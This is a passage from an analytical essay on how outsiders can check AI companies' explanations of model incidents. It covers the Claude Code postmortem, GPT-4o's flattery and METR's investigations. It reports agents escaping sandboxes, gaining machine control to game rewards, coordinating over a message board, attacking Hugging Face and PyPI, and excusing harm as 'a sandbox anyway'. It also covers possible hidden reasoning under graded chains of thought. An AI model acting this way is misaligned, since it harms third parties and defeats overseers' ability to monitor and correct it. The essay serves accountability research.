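| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

A hundred runs without misbehavior should hardly change anyone's mind about whether a model does something rare. If a researcher thought it equally likely that the model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs or never, those clean runs would lower the probability of the first possibility from 50% to about 47.5%. Even o3's sabotage in Palisade's test, which occurred in 7% of runs, was easy to miss. Someone who ran the test ten times had a 48% chance of seeing no sabotage.

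If a chatbot has a million conversations a day, something it does in one of every 1,000 conversations will happen about 1,000 times a day, and some of the users who see it will post screenshots. The screenshots may all be genuine even if nobody who tries can get the same answer. They are almost no help in estimating the rate, because people don't post the conversations in which nothing happened. A screenshot may also leave out an earlier message or a custom instruction that led the model to its answer.

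The arithmetic assumes that each run repeats the conditions of the original episode. If the behavior depends on a condition the researcher has not reproduced, even 3,000 runs will not produce it. Lemkin's agent deleted the database after days of work on one project, so a fresh agent with an empty project would not repeat those conditions.

### Instructions and models that outsiders cannot hold still

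A researcher who saves every prompt may still be missing some of the text that the model reads. In 2025, Willison found signs that GPT-5 had a hidden system prompt when used through the API, in addition to any prompt the programmer wrote. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products. That overlooks xAI, which had also published system prompts, though its collection had turned out to be incomplete. Companies also tend to show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, so outsiders usually can't read raw chains of thought as Wijk and colleagues could.

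The model can change too. In February 2025, xAI removed the line that had protected Musk and Trump. In tests that April, Grok still avoided the criticism it had made earlier, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might be steering Grok in other ways, such as further training. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such methods.

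OpenAI has made a firmer commitment to programmers. In a June 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), Ted Sanders, an OpenAI research manager, wrote that the company never silently changes a model in the API and gives any new version a new name. The exception was chatgpt-4o-latest, which was updated to match the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. That model had become notorious that spring for flattering its users. Researchers who want repeatable results should therefore use a dated snapshot, but most people use models through an app, where they cannot choose a snapshot.

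Model snapshots don't stay available either. OpenAI now lists o3 as no longer in production, so someone who doubts Transluce's or Palisade's results can read the saved transcripts but may not be able to run the same model again.

### Claude Code's users and Anthropic's postmortem

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had better records than most because the program runs on their own computers and keeps logs of its sessions there. In spring 2026, many of them complained that it had become worse. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) recounts a detailed analysis of such logs that appeared on GitHub in early April. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, had examined 6,852 sessions and reported a 67% drop in how much Claude reasoned.

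With that many sessions, chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large drop. But logs like these cannot show the cause, because both the work and the software may have changed over the same months. Laurenzo's monthly bill had also risen from $345 to $42,121, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much more work the agents were doing.

On April 14, Fortune (2026) reported how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained complaints about its quality. He pointed to "adaptive thinking", a feature introduced in February that lets the model adjust how much it reasons, and to a lower default effort level since early March. Nine days later, Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes.

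| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| An instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Anthropic confirmed in its postmortem that users had been right about the decline, and it thanked those who had posted reproducible examples. It had begun investigating reports in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual complaints, and neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems.

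The bug shows how a company with every record can fail to reproduce what its customers see. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From then on, Claude lost its earlier reasoning on every turn and continued without access to its reasons for previous choices. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal only, hid the problem from Anthropic's engineers. Repeating the same internal tests would not have helped, because they did not include the conditions that triggered the bug.

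The instruction to keep messages short passed several weeks of internal testing, either because the samples were too small or because the tests were the wrong ones. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. If that means the success rate fell from 50% to 47%, a tester would need roughly 4,400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it. No single user could have noticed such a small difference by feel, so those who complained of worse code that week either had tasks on which the effect was larger or were partly reacting to something else.

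The dates also let users check the postmortem against their own logs. None of the three changes explains a decline that began before March 4. Adaptive thinking, which Cherny had brought up, might explain it, but Anthropic did not list it among the causes. By Anthropic's account, the first two problems had been fixed by April 10 and the third did not begin until April 16, yet one user reported on GitHub that Opus 4.6 had become obviously worse from April 15. The user may have been off by a day or running an old version of the program that still had the bug, but there could also have been a fourth cause.

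Anthropic wrote that the API had not been affected. In April, users could have tested this claim by giving the same tasks to Claude Code and directly to the model. By the time the company published this, it had reversed all three changes, so only people who had saved such comparisons could still check it.

Some users had accused Anthropic of giving them worse service to save computing power. The company replied that it never intentionally makes its models worse. But it had deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing from its tests that this made Claude slightly less capable. It said it did this to reduce long delays, and it notified users in the program and let them switch back. Shorter reasoning both reduces delays and saves computing power, so outsiders cannot tell from logs on users' computers which of the two Anthropic cared about more.

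## Checking explanations that rest on training

Engineers can delete a line from a prompt in minutes and test the same model without it. An explanation based on training is much harder to check, because the proper comparison requires training another model without the suspected cause.

Suppose a company writes that its model cheated on a test because training had rewarded cheating. Training records can show that the model cheated during training and was rewarded for it, and earlier snapshots of the model can show when the behavior appeared. Neither establishes that the rewards caused the cheating months later, since a model that never received them might have cheated too. Testing this requires training a second version with only the suspected cause changed. Outsiders normally lack the records and the means to do that, so they depend on the comparisons the company chooses to run and publish.

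### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users excessively. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI explained the episode twice, briefly that week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

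| Question | April post | May post |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong in training? | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Several changes combined, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| How did that produce flattery? | No mechanism | The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check |
| What did tests find before release? | Not covered | Automated tests and a trial with users looked good, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off |
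| Why did OpenAI release it? | Not covered | Users in the trial liked it. OpenAI called the decision "the wrong call" |

Willison (2025), who had called the April post "relatively thin", compared the May post to a good postmortem of a service outage. In April OpenAI had mentioned users' ratings only as something it generally used to shape its models. It said in May that this update had added a new reward based on those ratings.

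A reward that is useful by itself can do harm when engineers mix it with others. In this invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.56. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60. The flattering answer scores higher whenever ratings make up more than 40% of the total, even though the main signal still favors the honest answer by the same amount.

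OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an "early assessment" and wrote only that the changes "may have" contributed. Outsiders got one real comparison when OpenAI restored the old version and the flattery subsided, which showed that something in the update was responsible. But the update had also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and the rollback reversed everything at once. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and found each beneficial, but it had no release test for sycophancy, so those results were little help in finding the cause. Separating the effects of three changes and their combinations would require training 2^3 = 8 versions, and the update contained more than three.

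OpenAI's account of its decision to release the update is better supported, because in it OpenAI admits overriding its own testers. The account also reveals a weakness in the trial that OpenAI did not spell out. The trial judged the new version partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used as a reward in training the update. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful.

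Press reports help establish what the behavior did to users. A New York Times article by Kashmir Hill described people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling", and it prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the update. Reporters can also check the account of the release, for instance by asking employees what the testers wrote and who overruled them. Interviews are much less useful for checking the reward explanation, because employees who have not retrained the model can only repeat the company's assessment.

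### A model trained beside a message board

OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion has the same gap between what the records show and what caused the behavior. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had trained its internal research model during a period when agents had found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. File dates and network logs can establish that overlap. The model's training episodes could also show whether it used the message board or was only in training at the same time.

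OpenAI also suggested that training had encouraged the behavior. In one episode, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could only query. It found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, copied the original into its submission and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI searched one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an expanded scale, which suggests that they remained a small part of the total.

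These findings show that training rewarded some of the behavior, which is more than OpenAI could show for GPT-4o, but not that the rewards led to the attack in July. The model was also getting better at hacking during training, and OpenAI was training it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Any of these could have produced both the rise in probing and the later attack. OpenAI's wording allows for this, saying that the rewarded probing "may have contributed" to the model's later conduct and that earlier use of improvised channels "likely" made a message board a more obvious idea.

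A good test would be for OpenAI to take a snapshot of the model from before the exposure and train two copies on the same tasks, one with the message board and internet access and one without. OpenAI would then give both copies an impossible task and an empty message board. If both started posting equally often, the exposure probably made little difference. To test the effect of the rewards, OpenAI could train another two copies with the same access but give one of them no credit for work that relied on it. OpenAI reported no such comparison in August.

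Wijk and colleagues could not check explanations that rest on training, because the agreed scope of their work excluded how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI also redacted some of what they wrote about how the company trained and used the model.

### Why OpenAI sealed the model

By July 23 OpenAI had shut down everything that used this family of research models and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It found one more snapshot still running and shut it down on July 29, the day the outside investigators arrived. It also moved the snapshots into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began encrypting them with new keys. Wijk and colleagues reported that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model either.

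The security case for this is strong. The model had repeatedly found unknown flaws in the software meant to contain it, and every new run would have given it another chance to find one. Agents had also taken control of a research cluster and obtained access tokens for the service that held OpenAI's cloud secrets. Until OpenAI rebuilt those systems, it had good reason to worry about the safety of anything stored near them, including the weights.

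But the seal meant that nobody could question the model, restart one of its transcripts or compare it with an earlier snapshot, so OpenAI's explanation of the model's motives and training rests on old records. The seal also makes one of the company's reassurances harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's instructions and software reduced attacks on infrastructure a hundredfold, but it built the test only after the incident. It had stopped using the research model by July 25, so the result may well come from other models. If so, it is weak evidence of how the research model would have behaved in ChatGPT.

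OpenAI kept the weights, so the loss may be temporary. It could run the snapshots on offline machines with a simulated Hugging Face. This would carry some risk, and the model might detect the simulation, but it would allow tests that reading more transcripts can't replace.

### What Anthropic's retraining can prove

Anthropic retrained a model for comparison to investigate why Mythos 5 reasoned so readily toward conclusions that let it continue, as it had during the PyPI attack. In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no single root cause.

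Researchers built 12 scenarios that tempted models into biased reasoning and had another model score the results from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2, but Opus 4.7 and several older models did slightly worse than Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 nevertheless did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercises, so this score captures only part of what made Mythos 5 unusual.

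The researchers then searched the training records. A classifier found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late. Anthropic took the lack of an increase as a sign that training did not directly encourage the habit. This reverses OpenAI's argument from a rising rate and needs the same caution, because a habit can earn rewards and still become less common if engineers fix the tasks that reward it or if other training discourages it. Comparing the rewards for episodes with and without biased reasoning on the same task would be more informative.

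A more specific search looked for episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts because its surroundings were simulated. These made up about 0.025% of its training, mostly in computer-use tasks where faults had blocked the intended solution. The model guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts and, in one case, paid with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway". It was right that it was in a sandbox, so these episodes are a plausible source of its later mistake on the real internet. But late in training, the excuse was somewhat more common in Opus 5 than in Mythos 5 on such tasks, and Opus 5 did far less harm in the rebuilt exercises.

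Anthropic's best evidence concerns what reduces the bias. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early alignment tasks and one without them. Some of these tasks were deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found the version trained without the tasks much more usable, so Anthropic released it, although its alignment scores were slightly worse. The company now calls dropping the tasks a mistake.

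For the follow-up, researchers took a snapshot from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued it with more alignment tasks.

| Model | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Shared snapshot, midway through training | about 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment tasks | about 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | about 4.1 |

Both later models came from the same snapshot, so this is good evidence that more alignment training lowers the score. It doesn't show what raised the score, because alignment training can reduce a bias that a lack of it didn't cause. The shared snapshot was already biased, with a score of 5.2.

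The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of the decision that Anthropic regrets. Anthropic had dropped a few early tasks, but the retrained model practiced on a broader set. The two original versions also differed in that only the released one had been penalized for asking unnecessary questions. A model that has learned not to ask might be less likely to check whether a target is in scope. Anthropic could learn more by restarting the PyPI transcript with both original versions, and still more by training a version that differs only in the penalty.

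Chance in training is another possible explanation. Running a finished model through the 12 scenarios many times gives a better estimate for that model, but the model is still the product of one training run. Anthropic originally dismissed the lower alignment scores of the version it released because they were within the variation it had seen between runs.

### When the reward could see the reasoning

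Some facts about training change how much weight other evidence deserves. In 2026 both companies disclosed that chains of thought had accidentally been visible to systems that help set a model's reward. If such a system penalizes an episode because the model wrote about cheating, the model can learn to stop cheating or just to stop writing about it.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in far fewer of Opus 4.6's episodes near the end of its training.

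In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, noting that its models wrote quite openly about misbehaving. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake with several models. Even specialists who read a lot of models' reasoning had been unable to tell this from the outside.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. OpenAI had found no clear difference between the scores its graders gave with and without the reasoning, and a measure of how much the reasoning reveals had stayed fairly constant. It had also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that measure unaffected.

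The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern, but still saw perhaps a 3% chance that a model had learned to leave out something alarming, such as a wish for power. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. If the model had mentioned such a wish in one in 1,000 of those, that would be only 15 in every million episodes, too few to noticeably change OpenAI's averages. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) In a training run of ten trillion tokens, the reviewer's rough guess, that share would still be about 150 million tokens.

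For an investigator, the main effect is that a missing admission becomes weaker evidence that the model did not know its target was real. In the earlier example, the chance that it knew was 20%. If a model that knew would normally admit it in its reasoning 60% of the time, a transcript with no admission lowers that chance to about 9%. If training has cut the rate of admission to 20%, the same transcript lowers it only to about 17%. An admission is still strong evidence, because a reward that punishes confessions does not encourage false ones.

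This bears on the fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 never questioned in its reasoning whether it was allowed to attack. Anthropic took this and similar omissions as signs that the model had not considered the harm carefully. That may be right, but Opus 4.6 is one of the models whose reasoning the company had exposed, so the omission is weaker evidence. The early version may have escaped the error near the end of training, but outsiders cannot tell how much the larger error had affected it.

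The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote freely about cheating, which is evidence against any strong pressure on them to hide it. They could still have learned to leave out other subjects. This might happen even if training never graded their reasoning directly. Redwood pointed out that models trained on an earlier model's output may learn to leave out the same things, and that rewards for the final answer can also change the reasoning before it.

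Outsiders could check whether the reward system received the model's reasoning, even without access to the weights. Redwood suggested inspecting 100 random samples of the reward system's exact inputs. If 8% of episodes were exposed, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9%. For the smaller Opus 4.6 error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, the chance is at most about 1%. A more sensitive check is to change only the reasoning in many stored episodes and see whether the reward changes.

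### What a substitute model can show

Outsiders who can't retrain a closed model can experiment on one with open weights. To test OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, for example, they could train two copies of the same open model, adding a reward for users' approval to only one. If that copy became more flattering than the other in repeated training runs, they would have shown that such a reward can cause flattery, but not that it did so in GPT-4o, because they don't know OpenAI's other rewards or how much weight each one had.

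Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with an impossible task, easy exploits and a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38% of runs. This makes OpenAI's training explanation more credible, since it shows that learning to cheat can lead a model to carry out such an attack. But the variant had received unusually strong training in cheating, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how that training compares with the research model's.

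A failure to reproduce a behavior is even harder to interpret. OpenAI ran smaller experiments in which graders could see the reasoning. Most of these experiments had more affected samples than any of its released models, but they did not change the features of the reasoning that OpenAI measured. Redwood Research found this convincing for those features, but objected that rare mentions of bad intentions might respond differently. Leading models may also undergo so much training that even a tiny affected fraction exceeds all the training in most published experiments.

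Open-weight experiments are more useful when they produce a prediction that someone can check against the closed model's records. Researchers could train some copies of an open model with a shared message board and others without one, then give all of them both easy and impossible tasks. If exposure to the board was enough to teach copies to look for other agents, the exposed copies should do so even on easy tasks. If they did so only when stuck, the explanation would have to include difficulty. Unsolved tasks were common on OpenAI's message board, which already suggests that difficulty played a part, but OpenAI could test this further by checking how often agents with easy tasks looked for the board.

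## Reading the terms on which outsiders were let in

Neither OpenAI's researchers nor Wijk and colleagues could run the sealed research model. But only Wijk and colleagues had to exclude its training from their investigation, and OpenAI published its own explanation of that training on the day their report came out. Readers can't tell from an outside investigation's findings alone which limits also applied to the developer, so they need to know the terms of the investigation too.

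### Six questions about the terms

A term of access matters if it could have kept a finding out of the report. The table lists six questions about the terms, with answers for the work at OpenAI.

| Question | At OpenAI | What this could have kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions and dates? | The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13 | Causes in training, and events before and after the attack |
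| Who chose the data? | OpenAI, though it later used a simple search rule like one the investigators had proposed | Activity that the searches missed |
| Could the investigators run the model? | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents | Tests of what the research model would have done in other circumstances |
| Who could redact? | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Numbers, quotations and technical details |
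| Who paid? | METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free credits | Probably little |
| Who decides on future access? | OpenAI | Criticism of OpenAI |

OpenAI said it chose the dates because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26 and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. These are reasonable limits for a study of that attack. But Hugging Face had its own logs, so the public already had a second source for much of it. OpenAI is the only source for the May message boards and for most of what agents did inside its own systems up to July 19, and the agreement excluded both from the investigation.

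The agreement also excluded the question of whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. OpenAI had already reported compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder. Another excluded question was whether the research model might have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for instance by generating training data for them. OpenAI's statement that it never meant to release the model does not rule out such indirect influence.

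The evidence was uneven even within the agreed dates. The investigators saw only one transcript, which they had requested, from the ten days before OpenAI replaced Artifactory on July 6. They relied on OpenAI's word that they were not missing any critical steps from that period.

The investigators also had to consult the data on OpenAI's premises, although they wrote much of the report elsewhere. In several footnotes, they acknowledge that they could not confirm a detail because they had already left. One such detail was whether an agent went through with an experiment that would probably ruin its own run. OpenAI had a security reason to keep the data on site. In an August post listed in its *Updates*, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

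### What a redaction notice covers

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Their report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes a redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, includes almost the same sentence. It means that the text notes any important redactions, not that there were none.

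Such a notice is worth a good deal. Suppose that investigators have a 30% chance of finding a serious problem and would always publish it if they could. If the company can secretly remove the problem, and does so half the time, 15% of investigations will find a problem that never appears and 70% will find none. The chance that a clean report hides a problem is then

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70) ≈ 18%

If the investigators can disclose that the company removed something important, a clean report with no such notice means they found nothing. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the right to mention a redaction can matter almost as much as the right to refuse it.

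The notice does not cover problems outside the investigation's scope or changes to how the investigators presented what was left. OpenAI returned comments, redactions or edits four times between August 2 and August 24, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They do not list these changes, so readers cannot tell whether an earlier draft was harsher.

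In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published two versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences. The second version responded to changes in Anthropic's report, but investigators could use the same method to disclose edits made after a company comments.

### Money and future access

The free credits are the least worrying of these terms. They paid for the computing the investigation needed, and their $400,000 value is less than 1% of the around $71 million in commitments that METR had raised in the six months to mid-August. Losing access to OpenAI would hurt METR much more than losing the credits, because METR cannot investigate a company's private records without the company's permission.

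Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this pressure in a footnote. They knew while they worked that a report could discourage AI companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and they write that this "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They add that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The footnote helps readers interpret the report, although it does not identify the judgment calls. Concern for future access gives investigators a reason to soften or omit criticism, but no reason to invent it. The findings that embarrass OpenAI therefore deserve more trust than praise such as the statement that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". An absence of criticism is weak evidence that there was nothing to criticize, especially on subjects the agreement excluded, such as OpenAI's own investigation.

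### The questions METR wanted to ask

On July 28, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a framework for such investigations. It covers which questions outsiders should answer about a model's propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways), what access they might need and how they should share the results. The table compares the main questions, as The Decoder and Wijk and colleagues describe them, with what the investigators could do at OpenAI.

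| METR's question | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Answered | Almost all were the internal research model or GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What were the conditions and instructions? | Partly answered | The report summarizes the instructions but does not reproduce them in full |
| Which safeguards were active? | Partly answered | Sol ran without its cybersecurity filters. Whether safeguards would have worked was out of scope |
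| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Answered | Transcripts cover July 7 to 13 well |
| How did their reasoning develop? | Answered | The investigators had raw chains of thought, though AI agents did most of the reading |
| Did they try to deceive people? | Partly answered | Searches found a few weak cases and could have missed stronger ones |
| Did copies of the models work together? | Answered | The message board and transcripts document it |
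| Was this part of a broader pattern? | Excluded | |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Excluded | |
| How did the behavior arise in training? | Excluded | |
| Would the planned fixes address the cause? | Excluded | |

The investigators could answer most of the questions about the episode itself. The four excluded questions would help most in predicting whether another OpenAI model will do something similar. They are also harder to answer, since they require evidence from other incidents, new experiments or training records, and OpenAI's staff were still busy with their own investigation. So the exclusions are not in themselves a sign that OpenAI had something to hide.

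METR's framework did not include the question of whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. OpenAI asked for it, and it was useful, but including it skewed the report's treatment of causes. The investigators could examine a cause that lay largely with the benchmark's makers, but not OpenAI's training of the model. Someone who read only their report could easily overestimate how much of the misbehavior the impossible tasks explain.

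The access also fell short of what METR had proposed. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI, but they could not run the main model or search its training data for similar incidents.

METR's framework estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggested that a narrower first one could establish basic facts sooner. Six days on site fits the narrower kind, and the investigators called their work "brief" in the title. A first stage is a poor substitute for the full investigation if no second stage follows, and METR's list of publications showed none as of November 23.

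### The dispute over the word "independent"

Critics objected to the arrangement's narrow date range, small team and sealed model. Some also argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact the text, withhold the credits and refuse to invite the investigators again. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial control that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted a law to require this if companies would not agree.

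Wijk and colleagues write in their report that OpenAI was very forthcoming and shared more data when they asked. The timeline in their appendix largely supports this. When the researchers asked for broader data during their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and the full set of message-board entries. On August 3 they proposed that OpenAI share still broader data, which would show whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They called the proposal optional and offered to continue with the data they had, as long as they could describe its limitations. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting the additional data would take too long.

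OpenAI changed course after tests by both sides showed that the investigators had well under half of the activity related to the attack. On August 12 it invited them back to analyze a more complete set of transcripts that it had collected. They replied with a list of what they would need to check that set, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of what they asked for. OpenAI had widened access on request since the first visit, but the nearly complete set came only after the tests had shown the size of the gap. The investigators' right to describe limitations may have helped, because otherwise OpenAI faced a report with a prominent warning that most of the evidence was missing.

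OpenAI also had an advantage in timing. It saw several drafts of the outsiders' report and used their findings in its own. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before both came out on August 26, so they could not correct or respond to it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The investigators' conclusions were more independent than their investigation. They formed their own view of the agents' motives, which differed from OpenAI's July explanation, and they tested whether the data OpenAI had selected was complete. But OpenAI set the dates, controlled the records and made the final decision on what non-public information could appear. The critics are right that these powers would be unacceptable in a formal accident inquiry, but that does not mean the findings are worthless. A company that wanted only a favorable report would have had little reason to hand over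 about a thousand more transcripts in the final week.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on September 9, is more generous. Anthropic said that METR's investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents would last eight weeks, with a possible extension, and that Anthropic staff would be free to share confidential information with the investigators.

The freedom to share may matter more than the extra time. At OpenAI, the investigators could request datasets but not retrieve them, and outsiders cannot request a record that they don't know exists. An employee who is free to talk can mention such a record without being asked. Anthropic had also promised METR the ability to sample from the models, so METR may be able to repeat the replays Anthropic used to explain why Mythos 5 attacked PyPI, and try edits that Anthropic did not.

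If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on November 4. METR had listed no report on the incidents as of November 23, which could mean that the two sides extended the work, that it started late or that the report was still in review.

That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also promised a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing, "employee-like access", and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued in response that METR could not play that role because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

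The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and can end it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The objection about staff is also fair. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR describes a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research.

SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center shared with some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, under which METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Disclosing these ties lets readers take them into account but does not weaken them.

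### What METR's reviews of Anthropic show about its independence

If those ties made METR too lenient, its reviews should show it. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR drew on more than the published report, since Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts and METR had obtained further non-public evidence.

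Later reviews were less favorable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from models that automate AI research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR then published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

The October 20 review has the weakest stated terms. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. They began before Anthropic announced its new terms for outside evaluators and expected the terms for later work to differ from theirs.

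Their best guess was that, as of July 2026, Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and that reason will no longer hold as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

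Anthropic did not redact this criticism, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their text. Readers still can't check all of the evidence behind the review, because the internal risk report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. The reviewers could at least tell readers that these examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

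METR had much more access for the two documents it published on November 5. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August risk report and a large amount of other non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

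The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

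| METR's work | Evidence | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and interviews | Redact non-public information | Some details, with notes where they were important |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

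Giving reviewers more access evidently does not mean that the public sees more. A reviewer who works from a single report can reveal few secrets, but one who sees how a company does its research will base conclusions on the material that competitors want. The same problem could arise in the investigation of Anthropic's four incidents if explaining the models' behavior depends on how Anthropic trained them.

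Heavy redaction also makes the reviewer's independence more important, because readers have to take more on trust. METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's arguments, which is encouraging evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever it reads. But it agreed that the risk was low in the 2025 review and in both autumn 2026 reviews, as either a lenient or a strict reviewer would have if the risk really was low. Readers therefore cannot tell from those reviews what METR would publish, or what Anthropic would let it publish, if METR concluded that the risk was high.

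In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing but cannot judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

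## Allowing for commercial incentives and late disclosure

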